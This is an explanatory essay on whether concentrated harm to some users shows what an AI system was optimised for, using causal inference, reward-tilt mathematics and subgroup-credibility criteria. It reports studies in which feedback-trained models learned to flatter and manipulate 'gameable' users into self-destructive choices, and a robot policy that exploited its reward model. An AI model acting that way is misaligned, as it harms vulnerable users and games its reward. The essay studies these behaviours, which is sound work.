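# Heterogeneous treatment effects as causal evidence of what an AI system was optimised for

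## The argument and the two causal effects it depends on

A treatment effect is the difference that an intervention, such as a drug, a law or a piece of software, makes to an outcome. Statisticians call treatment effects heterogeneous when they differ in size or direction between groups of people. Doctors use these differences to decide whom to treat. In disputes over artificial intelligence, people sometimes observe which users a system harmed and infer what its developer trained it to do.

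The inference is attractive because outsiders can rarely inspect how a company trained its product, while they can often find the people it hurt. Developers train a chatbot, or tune the ranking in a social media feed, to increase some quantity, such as user approval, clicks or time spent. That quantity is the system's objective, and the reward is the number that training assigns to each output as its measure of the objective. If a harmful behaviour earns reward only with certain people, those people should suffer most of the harm. In steps, the argument runs:

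1. The objective rewards a certain harmful behaviour more with some users than with others.
2. Training that optimises a system for this objective will shift its behaviour most with those users.
3. Harm of the kind that this behaviour produces falls mainly on those users.
4. So, probably, training optimised the system for this objective.

Recent lawsuits against OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, identify both a group of harmed users (the young) and an objective that would account for the harm. Eight US state attorneys general announced suits on 14 October 2026. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes these suits as coordinated, though the states filed them separately. Arizona's attorney general, Kris Mayes, wrote in a press release that the company "engineered ChatGPT to maximize compulsive use among minors", partly through "a trained tendency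 toward agreement" (quoted in RadarOnline's *OpenAI Hit With Lawsuit From 8 States*, 2026). IT-Online's *New lawsuits allege OpenAI negligence* (2026) describes a private suit concerning Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old with no history of mental health problems who died by suicide after talking with the chatbot. The complaint says that developing minds are not equipped for a platform designed to maximise engagement.

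OpenAI explains such cases differently. According to Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides*, the company responded to the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who also died by suicide, by attributing the harm in whole or in part to his "misuse" of the product. This explanation places the cause in how one person used the system and leaves out its training.

The first three steps do not entail the fourth, because all three could be true of a system that nobody optimised for the objective in question. Philosophers call this kind of inference abduction, or inference to the best explanation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abduction* (2011) illustrates it with two friends, Tim and Harry, who fell out badly. You hear that they were seen jogging together and conclude that they have made up. Then you learn that they are former business partners with money matters still to settle.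 The original premises are still true, but they no longer support the conclusion, which could not happen with a valid deduction. Similarly, learning that the harmed users spent five times as long with the system as anyone else may be enough to undermine the argument from concentrated harm.

In a 1965 passage that The Information Philosopher's *Inference to the Best Explanation* reproduces, Gilbert Harman says that one must be able to reject the alternative hypotheses before drawing such an inference. Bas van Fraassen's further worry, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also discusses, is that the best explanation on the list may only be the best of a bad lot, because nobody thought of the true one. A plaintiff who compares only "optimised for engagement" with "pure coincidence" could easily have left out the true explanation.

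### An assistant trained on thumbs-up ratings

In a hypothetical case, a company trains its chat assistant on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Users ask for its opinion on their plans, some of which are bad, such as stopping a prescribed medicine or putting all their savings into a friend's venture. The harmful output agrees with a bad plan, and the harmless output corrects it. One group of 100 users gives a thumbs-up to agreement, while the other 900 users give it to correction.

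The assistant's base policy is its distribution of outputs before optimisation for the objective. Under this policy, it agrees with 10% of bad plans from each group. After this training, it agrees with 40% of bad plans from the agreement group and 5% of those from the correction group.

The pattern has an experimental precedent. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained a language model over repeated rounds on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by language models. In one setting, modelled on conversations with a therapist, they made some users "gameable", meaning that harmful tactics could win positive feedback from them. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to encourage those users' self-destructive wishes while giving everyone else appropriate advice. It could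 tell them apart because the users' background descriptions supplied cues, which are observable features on which a system can condition its behaviour. Williams and colleagues defend the simulated feedback as plausible only for certain minorities of real users.

Real users seem to divide along these lines, though the proportions are uncertain. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) classes about 9.5% of the online discussions of ChatGPT it examines as expressing serious concern about sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear. Other participants, including a mental health professional, defended it. Choosing between AIs is closer to giving a thumbs-up than posting about them is, and in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), most participants who were given the choice preferred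 a sycophantic AI to more balanced ones. They chose it because the conversation was easy and they felt understood, not for the quality of its advice. The agreement group may therefore be much larger in reality than the tenth of users that the invented case assumes.

### Potential outcomes

The ratings changed the assistant's behaviour if it would have behaved differently without them. Hernán and Robins (2020), in *Causal Inference*, introduce the idea with two patients who each receive a new heart. Zeus dies within five days but would have lived without the transplant, so it had an effect on his survival. Hera lives and would have lived anyway, so it had no effect on hers. Each patient has two potential outcomes, one with the treatment and one without, and the effect for that patient is the difference between them.

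In practice nobody can compute that difference for a single person. As Bai, Shaikh and Tabord-Meehan (2025), in *A Primer on the Analysis of Randomized Experiments*, point out, we never observe both outcomes for the same individual. Researchers therefore estimate averages, ideally by assigning the treatment at random, so that treated and untreated people are alike on average in every other respect. Write Y(1) for a person's outcome with the treatment and Y(0) for the outcome without it, and let E stand for the average over people. Then:

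- average treatment effect = E[Y(1) − Y(0)], taken over everyone;
- conditional average treatment effect for group g = E[Y(1) − Y(0) | group = g], taken over the members of g only.

Effects are heterogeneous between groups when the conditional effects differ. The overall average can hide this difference completely. Hernán and Robins construct a family of twenty in which a transplant cuts the men's risk of death from 60% to 40% and raises the women's by the same amount. The average effect is zero, and a doctor who knew only that would have no reason to treat the sexes differently.

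The thumbs-up assistant is much like that transplant. The treatment is training on ratings, and the outcome is agreement with a bad plan. The conditional effect is +30 percentage points in the agreement group and −5 points in the correction group. If everyone brings the same number of bad plans, the average effect is 0.1 × 30 − 0.9 × 5, or −1.5 points. The company could truthfully report that training on ratings had made its assistant slightly less likely to endorse bad plans.

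A difference in effect between groups also doesn't show which feature of the groups causes it. In another example from Hernán and Robins, transplants raise the risk of death by 30 percentage points among Romans but not at all among Greeks. Nationality may not cause this difference. Greek surgeons may be better, in which case improving surgery in Rome would remove it. Hernán and Robins would then call nationality a surrogate effect modifier and quality of care a causal one. In a complaint against a chatbot, being a minor could likewise be a surrogate for something else, such as using the chatbot alone at night.

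### Using the system and training the system

So far the treatment has been training, but in most discussions of harmful technology it is use. The exposure effect is the difference that using the system makes to a user. The training effect is the difference that optimising for the objective makes to the system's behaviour towards that user. The argument concludes something about training, but its evidence tends to be about use.

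One line of arithmetic connects the two. For a given user, compare the harm suffered with no system at all, with a system that follows the base policy, and with the optimised system:

harm(optimised) − harm(none) = [harm(base) − harm(none)] + [harm(optimised) − harm(base)]

The left-hand side is the exposure effect. The last bracket is the part of it that the training effect causes, and the bracket before it is the harm the system would have done anyway. Even a well-run study comparing users with non-users can estimate only the sum of the two brackets, so a concentration of harm in one group could come from either.

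Meta's Project Mercury shows how easily a reader can confuse the two effects. In 2020, Meta's researchers worked with the survey firm Nielsen to measure what happened when people deactivated Facebook and Instagram. According to court filings described in Dawn's *Meta buried evidence of social media harm* (2025), people who stopped using Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety, loneliness and social comparison. Meta replied that the method was flawed. According to IBTimes UK's *Meta Buried Research Linking Instagram To Teen Harm*, Meta spokesman Andy Stone said the study was a pilot and found only that people who believed Facebook was bad for them felt better without it.

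Stone questions whether the study measured the exposure effect properly. Even if it did, it compared Facebook as it stood with no Facebook, and did not vary what the feed was optimised to do. A feed in plain date order might have made people just as miserable. According to Jacobs, in *Meta shut down an internal study*, the same filing also describes engagement-optimising algorithms that spread material on eating disorders and body dysmorphia to teenagers. That is a claim about the objective, and the deactivation result gives it little support beyond showing that there was harm to explain. Meta agreed in August 2026 to settle most of the states' claims for up to $18 billion, according to Ingram (2026), in *That $18-billion Facebook case is based mostly on vibes*, but a settlement does not resolve the causal question.

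For some purposes, knowing the exposure effect is enough. After Babel's *Mountains of Evidence* asks whether ordinary use of social media exposes young people to unreasonable risk, which it calls the product safety question. A parent can act on the answer without knowing what the ranking system maximises.

Many studies do not establish even the exposure effect. Heavy users of a product may fare worse because lonely or depressed people use it more. After Babel traces this objection through a decade of argument over social media. According to *How a Chatbot's Response Style Shapes a Classroom* (2026), a four-week randomised study of chatbot use by Fang and colleagues found no significant effect of the assigned conditions, but heavier voluntary use was associated with greater loneliness and emotional dependence. Because participants chose how much to use the chatbot, that association establishes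 neither an exposure effect nor a training effect.

### Three factors in the harm to a group

The harm that a system's outputs do to a typical member of a group depends on how often that person uses it, how often it behaves harmfully when used, and how much damage each harmful output does:

harm per user = frequency of use × rate of harmful behaviour × susceptibility

Susceptibility here means how much harm a user suffers from a given output. With group averages in the three places, the product is exact only if the factors vary independently within the group, so it is best read as a guide to where a difference might come from. It also leaves out any good that the system does. Here are two histories of the thumbs-up assistant, with harm in arbitrary units:

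| History | Group | Bad plans discussed per user | Rate of agreement | Harm per agreement | Harm per user |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on ratings | Agreement | 10 | 40% | 1 | 4 |
| Trained on ratings | Correction | 10 | 5% | 1 | 0.5 |
| Never trained on ratings | Agreement | 20 | 10% | 2 | 4 |
| Never trained on ratings | Correction | 5 | 10% | 1 | 0.5 |

Harm is eight times as high in the agreement group in both halves of the table. In the lower half, the assistant treats everyone alike, and the whole difference comes from how much people use it and how badly a wrong answer hurts them. Someone who sees only the last column cannot tell which of the two cases occurred.

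Optimisation directly affects the rate of harmful behaviour, because training changes the system's outputs. It can also affect how often people use the system, but only through those outputs. For example, people who enjoy agreement may come back for more of it. This is true even when the objective is time spent, since the system can increase use only through what it shows or tells people. Training does not change users' susceptibility at first, but susceptibility can change over time. Two plaintiffs in the suits that IT-Online describes, Mariah Hill and Garrett Works, allege that manipulation over several months ended in psychosis. If they are right, earlier conversations may have made later ones more dangerous.

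### Four claims of rising strength

People who point to concentrated harm may have any of four conclusions in mind:

1. The system behaves differently towards different groups.
2. Training caused the difference.
3. Training for this particular objective caused it.
4. The developer intended it.

As the table shows, figures on harm do not establish even that the system behaves differently towards different groups. To establish that, someone has to examine the outputs each group received, or send the system matched messages that differ only in a cue.

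We can attribute a behaviour to training only if we know how the system behaved beforehand. Williams and colleagues could check this because they had the original model, which was almost entirely unproblematic in most of their settings. They concede that, for language models in general, it remains somewhat unclear how much sycophancy comes from reinforcement learning (training by reward) and how much was already present in the text on which developers first train a model. An assistant might agree more with anxious users simply because people in that text agree more with anxious people.

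Blaming a particular objective is harder still, because a commercial system goes through several kinds of training, each with more than one component. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, study reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which a model learns from people's judgements of its answers. They call the earlier evidence that this training strengthens sycophancy "mostly observational". It often leaves unclear whether the learned reward, the optimisation algorithm or the two together caused the increase. They give a formula for when a given reward will push behaviour in a given direction, which makes the argument's second step precise.

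The pattern of harm is very little evidence of what a developer intended. In the experiments of Williams and colleagues, the model learned from ratings to single out gameable users without being instructed to, so a developer who wanted only satisfied customers could have produced the same result. Mayes's word "engineered" therefore needs other evidence, such as internal documents. The Meta filing offers some. In Jacobs's account of it, the company often blocked tests of more restrictive features over concerns that they might hurt user growth. If accurate, this suggests that Meta was willing to tolerate harm for the sake of growth, which is a serious charge but falls short of a plan to harm a particular group. The News International's *OpenAI sued by eight states over ChatGPT youth safety* reports the states' allegation that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to be agreeable in order to earn users' trust.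 That allegation doesn't establish such a plan either, because a company can want its product to be agreeable to everyone without intending, or even noticing, that it agrees most with the people whom agreement hurts.

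## How an objective predicts which users will be affected

Shapira and colleagues' formula predicts which users training will affect most by calculating the change in any behaviour separately for each prompt. It uses the system's behaviour before training (the base policy) and the reward's scores for its outputs. The formula is exact for an idealised form of training that finds the best possible trade-off between earning reward and staying close to the base policy.

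### Maximising reward under a penalty

Developers rarely maximise reward alone. As *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains, a model that does so can collapse onto a narrow set of high-scoring responses that exploit errors in the reward. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from the base policy. Write π₀(y) for the base policy's probability of producing output y, π(y) for the trained policy's probability, and r(y) for the reward. Training then looks for the π that maximises

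average reward under π − (1/β) × KL(π ‖ π₀)

KL stands for the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the average of log[π(y)/π₀(y)] over the trained policy's outputs. It is zero when the two policies are identical, and it grows as the trained policy puts more weight on outputs that the base policy seldom produced. The tilt strength β sets the price of this departure, and a larger β makes it cheaper. (Many papers use β for the penalty itself, so a large β in those papers means weak optimisation.)

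*On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the solution in a few lines of calculus. The probabilities must add up to one, so we add a term with a multiplier λ for that constraint, differentiate with respect to each π(y), and set the result to zero:

r(y) − (1/β) × (log[π(y)/π₀(y)] + 1) + λ = 0

Rearranging gives log π(y) = log π₀(y) + β r(y) + a constant that is the same for every output. Taking exponentials gives

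π(y) = π₀(y) × exp(β r(y)) / Z

where Z is the average of exp(β r) under the base policy. In words, training multiplies each output's old probability by exp(β × reward) and then rescales the results so that they add up to one. This is an exponential tilt of the base policy. Adding the same constant to every reward changes nothing, because Z grows by the same factor, so only differences in reward matter.

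Only the tilted policy reaches the objective's maximum. An identity in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) implies that any policy falls short of that maximum by exactly its KL divergence from the tilted policy, divided by β. A model that cannot reproduce the tilted policy therefore does best on this objective when its KL divergence from that policy is as small as possible.

### The covariance theorem

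To track a behaviour, give each output a number g(y), such as 1 if the output is harmful and 0 if it is not. Under the tilted policy, the average of g is the base policy's average of g × exp(β r), divided by Z. Subtracting the original average of g leaves the theorem of Shapira and colleagues:

change in average g = Cov₀(g, exp(β r)) / Z

Cov₀ is the covariance under the base policy. It is positive when outputs with a high g also tend to have a high exp(β r). Training therefore increases a behaviour exactly when the behaviour is positively correlated with exp(β r) among the outputs the system was already producing. The Price equation in biology has the same form. *Is information a selectable trait?* (2014) describes it as linking the change in a trait's average to the covariance between the trait and fitness.

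When optimisation is weak, exp(β r) is close to 1 + β r and Z is close to 1, which gives the first-order form:

change in average g ≈ β × Cov₀(g, r)

For a behaviour that an output either shows or doesn't, with a base rate of p, the covariance has a simple value:

Cov₀(g, r) = p(1 − p) × reward gap

The exact version for this binary case replaces the reward gap with a gap in exponential weights. If m₁ is the average of exp(β r) over harmful outputs and m₀ its average over harmless ones, then

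change in harmful rate = p(1 − p) × (m₁ − m₀) / Z

The factor p(1 − p) measures how much the base policy's behaviour varies. It is largest when the policy behaves harmfully half the time and zero when it always or never does, in which case there is no variation for the reward to select from.

An objective can affect some users differently from others even though its gradient, the direction of change in the system that raises the objective fastest during training, has no entry for any group of people. Shapira and colleagues show that, as β increases, a behaviour grows at a rate equal to its covariance with the reward under the policy reached so far. Each prompt has its own covariance. If people who like agreement write recognisably different prompts from people who like correction, the covariance between agreement and reward can be positive on the first group's prompts and negative on the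 second's. The same objective then raises agreement with the first group and lowers it with the second, although nobody singled out either group.

These formulas predict only the rate of harmful behaviour, and leave out how much people use the system and how susceptible they are.

### Two groups with opposite reward gaps

Suppose the thumbs-up assistant now starts by agreeing with only 2% of bad plans from either group. Training counts a thumbs-up as +1 and a thumbs-down as −1. The 100 users in the agreement group always give +1 to agreement and −1 to correction, so their reward gap is +2. The 900 users in the correction group do the opposite, so their gap is −2. Real ratings would vary within each kind of output, but constant rewards keep the arithmetic simple.

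At β = 1, the tilt multiplies the probability of an output rated +1 by e (2.718) and that of an output rated −1 by 1/e (0.368). For the agreement group, the weight on agreement becomes 0.02 × 2.718 = 0.054 and the weight on correction becomes 0.98 × 0.368 = 0.361, so agreement's share of the total is 13.1%. For the correction group, the multipliers are swapped and agreement's share falls to 0.28%. The table compares these exact rates with the first-order formula. The last column assumes every user brings the same number of bad plans.

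| β | Agreement group, exact | Agreement group, first-order | Correction group, exact | Correction group, first-order | All users, exact |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 2% | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| 0.1 | 2.4% | 2.4% | 1.6% | 1.6% | 1.7% |
| 1 | 13.1% | 5.9% | 0.28% | −1.9% | 1.6% |
| 2 | 52.7% | 9.8% | 0.04% | −5.8% | 5.3% |

The first-order formula is almost exact at β = 0.1, but at β = 1 it predicts less than half of the true rate for the agreement group and an impossible negative rate for the correction group. The formula is linear in β, whereas the true rate rises faster as agreement becomes more common and levels off as it approaches zero. The formula still predicts the correct direction in every row, so it is a better guide to which group will see more of the behaviour than to how much more.

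The penalty explains why the assistant agrees with only 13.1% of these users' bad plans, even though they would reward it every time it agreed. Agreeing with every bad plan would raise the average reward from −0.96 to +1, but the KL divergence from the base policy would be log 50, or about 3.9. At β = 1, the net score would be −2.9, compared with −0.88 for the tilted policy.

The overall rate of agreement with bad plans, shown in the last column, first falls because the correction group is nine times as large, then rises as the agreement group's rate climbs steeply. It returns to its starting value of 2% by about β = 1.2. At β = 1 it is still below that value, although the agreement group already receives more than six times as much bad advice as before. Shapira and colleagues' guarantee that the average over a mixture of prompts moves in the direction of the average covariance likewise holds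 only up to some limit on β.

### The log-odds rule

The odds of a harmful output are its probability divided by the probability of a harmless one. When reward is constant within each kind of output, the tilt multiplies the top of this fraction by exp(β × harmful reward) and the bottom by exp(β × harmless reward), and Z cancels:

odds after training = odds before training × exp(β × reward gap)

Taking logarithms,

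shift in log-odds = β × reward gap

*Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (2026) gives the equivalent rule for any pair of responses to the same prompt. In the example, with β = 1, a gap of +2 multiplies the odds of agreement by 7.4, from 1:49 to about 1:6.6. A gap of −2 divides them by 7.4, to about 1:362.

The formula doesn't include the base rate, so if we plot each group's shift in log-odds against its reward gap, the points should lie on a straight line through the origin with slope β. The base rate still affects the change in percentage points, since the same shift in log-odds raises a 2% rate to 13% but a 50% rate to 88%.

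This prediction is much more specific than "the people who like flattery will be harmed". Groups with small positive gaps should show small increases in the behaviour, and groups with negative gaps should receive less of it than before training. People who complain about harmful products seldom mention the users who should have benefited, but the objective makes predictions about those users too.

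When rewards vary within each kind of output, the exact shift is log(m₁/m₀). For small β, this is close to β × reward gap, but the two can differ greatly as β grows.

### Best-of-N selection and ranked feeds

A developer can also optimise without training the model any further. In best-of-N sampling, the system draws N outputs from the base policy, scores them and shows the user the one with the highest score. N now plays the part of β. If no two outputs tie, Shapira and colleagues show that

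change in average g = N × Cov₀(g, U^(N−1))

where U is the share of the base policy's outputs that score no higher than the output in question. Again, the behaviours that go with high reward become more common. *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling* (2024) finds that the selected output beats a single base output with probability N/(N + 1), and that the best possible policy with the same KL divergence would improve on this by less than one percentage point.

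Thumbs-up ratings often tie, so in the example it is easier to calculate the rates directly. Someone in the agreement group sees agreement unless all N candidates are corrections, which gives a rate of 1 − 0.98^N. With seven candidates the rate is 13.2%, about the same as training at β = 1, and with 37 it is about the same as at β = 2. Someone in the correction group sees agreement only if every candidate agrees, which practically never happens with seven candidates. Ties also limit how far selection can move the system. The usual formula for the divergence, log N − (N − 1)/N, grows without limit as N increases, but *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) treats it as only an upper bound. For the agreement group, the true divergence can't exceed log 50, the value it would have if selection returned agreement every time.

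A social media feed does something similar with other people's posts. The pool of available posts takes the place of the base policy, and predicted engagement that of the reward. According to *ranking by engagement* (2023), platforms choose for each user the items they predict the user will click on, reply to or share. If a feed shows only the top share of the pool, any other attribute of the posts shifts according to its covariance with predicted engagement. The shift is easy to compute if the attributes are jointly normal, as in the model in *ranking by engagement*. If a feed shows the top 10% of candidates by predicted clicks, those posts average about 1.75 standard deviations above the pool in predicted clicks. If harmfulness has a correlation of 0.3 with predicted clicks for one user and −0.3 for another, the first user's feed will be about half a standard deviation more harmful than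 the pool, and the second user's about half a standard deviation less harmful.

The correlations differ because the chance of a click depends on the user, while a misleading post is equally misleading whoever sees it. The best predictors of a click are often how the user has responded to similar posts and how other people have responded to this one. If someone has clicked on posts about extreme diets, the covariance between extreme dieting content and predicted clicks will therefore be higher for them, and their feed will show more of those posts.

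Real platforms combine several predictions, and the weights on those predictions affect which users the feed will serve badly. *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (2026) models the ranking on X, formerly Twitter, as a weighted sum of predicted engagement probabilities. In its example, a reply has a weight of 13.5 and a like 0.5. A post that a user has a 2% chance of replying to then scores 0.27, slightly more than the 0.25 of a post the user has a 50% chance of liking. If provocation draws replies, a ranking like this should send the most provocation to people who can't resist answering it, whereas a ranking by likes alone might send them very little.

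Testing such a prediction requires the covariance over the whole pool of posts, including those the platform never showed. *ranking by engagement* points out that a platform which penalises low-quality posts will show only the most engaging of them. Engagement and low quality will then be positively correlated among the posts users see, even if they are unrelated in the pool. Platforms also make hundreds of adjustments besides engagement, so a prediction from clicks alone may fail even for a feed that ranks mostly by clicks.

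### More than two kinds of output

An assistant can respond to a bad plan in ways other than agreeing or correcting, such as giving a vague reply, and these other options can change the prediction. *CriticHack* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) shows this in experiments where a robot had to open the middle one of several drawers. The researchers trained the robot's policy against Robometer, a reward model that scores camera images of each attempt. Before training, successful attempts scored 0.64 on average, attempts that opened the wrong drawer scored 0.61, and all attempts together averaged 0.32, because most failures achieved very little. Training raised the success rate by 10.2 percentage points and the rate of wrong-drawer failures by 10.9 points. When the researchers instead rewarded actual completion of the task, as measured in the simulator, the success rate rose by 13.9 points and the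 rate of wrong-drawer failures barely changed.

Under weak optimisation, a harmful output becomes more common when its average reward exceeds that of the outputs it competes with, even if the best output earns more. Suppose that an assistant agrees with 2% of bad plans, corrects 18% and gives a vague reply to the other 80%. A group of users values correction at 1, agreement at 0.5 and vagueness at 0. At β = 1, correction rises to 37%, but agreement also rises, to 2.5%, even though these users prefer correction. The binary formula predicts the rise in agreement only if the reward gap compares agreement with all the assistant's other replies, including vague ones. A survey that asked users only whether they preferred agreement or correction would lead to the wrong prediction that agreement falls.

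Luo and colleagues tested the rule in nine sets of training runs. The predicted direction was right in all nine, including seven where they had made the prediction before training. They also compared the sizes of the predicted and measured changes in a more restricted set-up, where training could only choose among 24 fixed sequences of random noise that steer the robot. Across 26 settings, the rank correlation between the two was 0.89 for wrong-object failures. This is good evidence for the mathematics of the tilt, which Shapira and colleagues' own tests on reward models also support. It is weaker evidence about chatbots and their users, because it comes from two tasks and one kind of robot, with a reward that the researchers could observe directly.

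### Where the prediction fails

The tilt multiplies existing probabilities, so a behaviour with a base rate of zero stays at zero however much reward it would earn. A low but nonzero base rate gives much less protection. With a reward gap of 2, a behaviour that starts at 0.1% reaches only 0.7% at β = 1, but 75% at β = 4. This may be how Williams and colleagues obtained harmful behaviour from a mostly unproblematic language model. In practice, training can reward only the outputs that the system samples, and it may never sample something that happens once in ten million replies. Training can also create behaviour that the base policy never showed, which can't be predicted by counting what that policy did. Luo and colleagues found such new behaviour when they retrained the robot's whole policy, so they treat the tilt as only a first-order description in that case.

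Groups also share the system's parameters. The formula treats each prompt separately, but training that changes the response to one prompt can change the responses to others. Luo and colleagues show this in another task, where the robot had to stack a red cube on a block and ignore a decoy. The initial policy chose a cube by its position, and Robometer gave higher scores to stacks from the second position. With a near-red decoy in that position, training raised wrong-cube stacks from 20% to 69%. The researchers then kept the same positions but trained on the near-red decoy and a blue one together. With the blue decoy, Robometer's score depended more on which cube the robot had stacked, and this favoured the correct one. The policy chose the same position in both cases and the pooled reward favoured the correct cube, so wrong-cube stacks disappeared. Training an assistant on everybody's ratings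 could protect a minority in the same way, most obviously when the assistant can't tell the groups apart. If the majority rewarded the harmful behaviour, shared parameters would instead spread the harm to people who never rewarded it.

Extreme rewards can reverse the direction of the effect as β grows. Shapira and colleagues construct a case in which every harmful output earns 1, while harmless outputs usually earn 0 and occasionally earn much more. If one correction in a hundred is so well put that it earns 5, and the rest earn 0, the average reward for correction is only 0.05, so the reward gap favours agreement. With a base rate of 2%, agreement rises to 2.9% at β = 0.5. It falls to 2.2% at β = 1 and below 0.1% at β = 2, because exp(β × 5) has grown so large that the rare correction outweighs everything else. By the same arithmetic, a group that dislikes flattery on average may still receive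 a lot of it if a few kinds please its members enormously. Luo and colleagues saw a reversal in practice in the drawer task. When strong optimisation settled on the highest-scoring attempts, wrong-drawer failures became dominant and success fell.

Finally, the tilt describes where training would end up, but developers often stop before then. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) models how training unfolds. In its model, the penalty pulls the log-odds of bad outputs back towards their starting value at a speed proportional to how far they have moved. If the reward pushes each group's log-odds at a constant speed, stopping early leaves every group partway to its final shift. If training stopped when both groups' log-odds had moved half the distance to their β = 1 values, the assistant would agree with 5.3% of the agreement group's bad plans and 0.7% of the correction group's, the same rates as at β = 0.5.

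The groups may change at different speeds, however. The agreement group supplies only a tenth of the ratings. If each group's log-odds move at a speed proportional to its share of the ratings, the agreement group will have covered about 23% of its distance by the time the correction group has covered 90%. The assistant would then agree with about 3% of the agreement group's bad plans, compared with 13% eventually. An audit at that point would find little sign of the objective in the group it will eventually affect most. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) warns that the change in a real system depends on the model's capacity, the optimisation procedure and how reward varies across responses. It adds that the size of the corresponding effect in working systems is still unmeasured.

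## Fixing the prediction before seeing the outcome

An investigator can use the tilt to make a prediction for each group of users before knowing who was harmed. In practice, people usually start from the harm and look for an objective that would explain it. Both approaches can lead to the claim that the objective predicts harm to the group that suffered it, but the claim is much weaker when the investigator started from the harm.

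### Searching for the harmed group

Suppose a system affects everyone equally. An auditor divides its users into 20 groups by age, sex, region and so on, and tests whether the effect on each group is unusual. At the 5% significance level, each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95^20, or 64%. With three tests it would be 14%. If the auditor also looks at five kinds of harm, the number of tests rises to 100 and a false alarm is almost certain.

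One remedy is to divide the 5% threshold by the number of tests, so that each of the 20 has to meet a threshold of 0.25%. This makes real differences harder to detect, and it only works if someone has counted the tests. In a public controversy, reporters, lawyers and worried parents each look at the users they know about, and nobody records how many groups they checked before one reached the headlines.

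Chernozhukov, Demirer and colleagues (2025), in *Generic Machine Learning Inference on Heterogeneous Treatment Effects in Randomized Experiments*, found subgroup comparisons in 76 of 189 trials in leading economics journals. They warn that choosing subgroups after a trial invites overfitting, but they don't want to rule out searching for them, because that would discard information. Their method splits the data at random, uses machine learning on one part to predict who will have the largest effects, and estimates the effects in the other part. Because the answer depends on the split, they repeat the procedure many times and take medians. Finding differences that nobody anticipated takes a larger sample, so they advise researchers to specify in advance any difference they consider important.

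Splitting the data protects against chance patterns, but not against an explanation someone chose after seeing the results. If teenagers really suffer most, they will suffer most in both halves of the data. An objective picked to explain the first half will fit the second just as well, whether or not anyone trained the system for it.

### What makes a subgroup claim credible

Medical researchers have long experience of subgroup claims that turned out to be false. In *Development of the Instrument to assess the Credibility of Effect Modification Analyses* (Schandelmaier, Briel and colleagues, 2020), they give chance as the fundamental reason: anyone who examines enough groups will find an apparent difference, even if the treatment affects every patient equally. Their instrument, ICEMAN, has five core questions for a randomised trial:

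1. Did the investigators correctly predict the direction of the difference?
2. Does earlier evidence support it?
3. Does a statistical test of the difference between the groups make chance an unlikely explanation?
4. Did the investigators test only a few characteristics, or allow for the number they tested?
5. If the characteristic is continuous, such as age, did they avoid arbitrary cut points?

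The accompanying manual, *Instrument for the Credibility of Effect Modification Analyses (ICEMAN)* (Schandelmaier, Briel and colleagues, 2020), treats a plan to "look at age" without a stated direction as probably little better than no hypothesis. The first large trial of aspirin in people with transient ischaemic attacks (mini-strokes) found that the drug prevented strokes in men but not in women. The investigators may have planned to compare the sexes, but they had not predicted which would benefit more. Many doctors withheld aspirin from women for years, but later studies did not reproduce the difference.

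A prediction that fails should also count against the claim. Investigators comparing two drugs for septic shock expected vasopressin to have its greatest advantage in the most severe cases, but the advantage seemed to lie in the less severe ones. The manual treats this reversal as a serious weakness, even if someone can now easily think of a reason for it. A trial of two kinds of nail for broken shins provides a much stronger case. Its published protocol had predicted which fractures would do better with which nail, and explained why in terms of the blood supply inside the bone.

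The manual's other questions, about how many characteristics investigators tested and how they chose cut points, also apply to claims about AI. The manual gives its highest rating for the number tested when it is three or fewer, and its lowest when it is more than ten without any correction. Investigators in one surgical trial tested over 20 and concluded that patients on low-dose aspirin benefited less from an operation on the carotid artery. A later trial that assigned the dose at random found the opposite. In a breast cancer study, investigators searched for the threshold that gave the largest difference between groups. The manual puts thresholds chosen this way in its least credible category. An investigator who tries several definitions of a "heavy user" makes the same mistake. An age limit of 18 is safer, because the law set it before anyone looked at the harm.

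A steady trend across several ordered groups is even better evidence than an unusual result in one group, because it is less likely to occur by chance. In a trial of tranexamic acid for bleeding patients, treatment within an hour of injury cut the risk of death from bleeding by 32%, and treatment between one and three hours cut it by 21%. After three hours, the drug seemed to raise the risk by 44%.

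ICEMAN ends with an overall rating. Two answers in the worst category usually limit a claim to "low" credibility, even if every other answer is favourable. Someone who picks out a group after seeing the harm, from more than ten candidates and without correcting for the number of candidates, would receive two such answers. A "low" rating corresponds to a 25–50% probability that the difference is real, but these percentages are expert judgements. Schandelmaier and colleagues concede that their thresholds are arbitrary and that they may never be able to validate the ratings, because researchers rarely try to replicate subgroup findings. ICEMAN is also designed for randomised trials, which disputes about AI seldom have, and a high rating means only that the effect probably differs between groups.

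### Making theories elaborate

The statistician William Cochran asked R. A. Fisher, who pioneered randomised experiments, how researchers could get causal answers from studies without randomisation. Fisher replied, "Make your theories elaborate." Cochran took Fisher to mean that researchers should work out as many consequences of a causal hypothesis as they can and check each one.

Adding predictions to a theory in advance makes it less likely to succeed by luck, because the theory fails if any of its main predictions fails. Multiple tests raise the chance of a lucky success in a search, where one success among many attempts is enough to support a claim. Suppose an investigator predicts whether a behaviour will rise or fall in each of four groups, and the true directions are independent coin flips. The chance of getting at least one right is 15 in 16, while the chance of getting all four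 right is 1 in 16. The chance of predicting the exact order of four groups by luck is 1 in 24.

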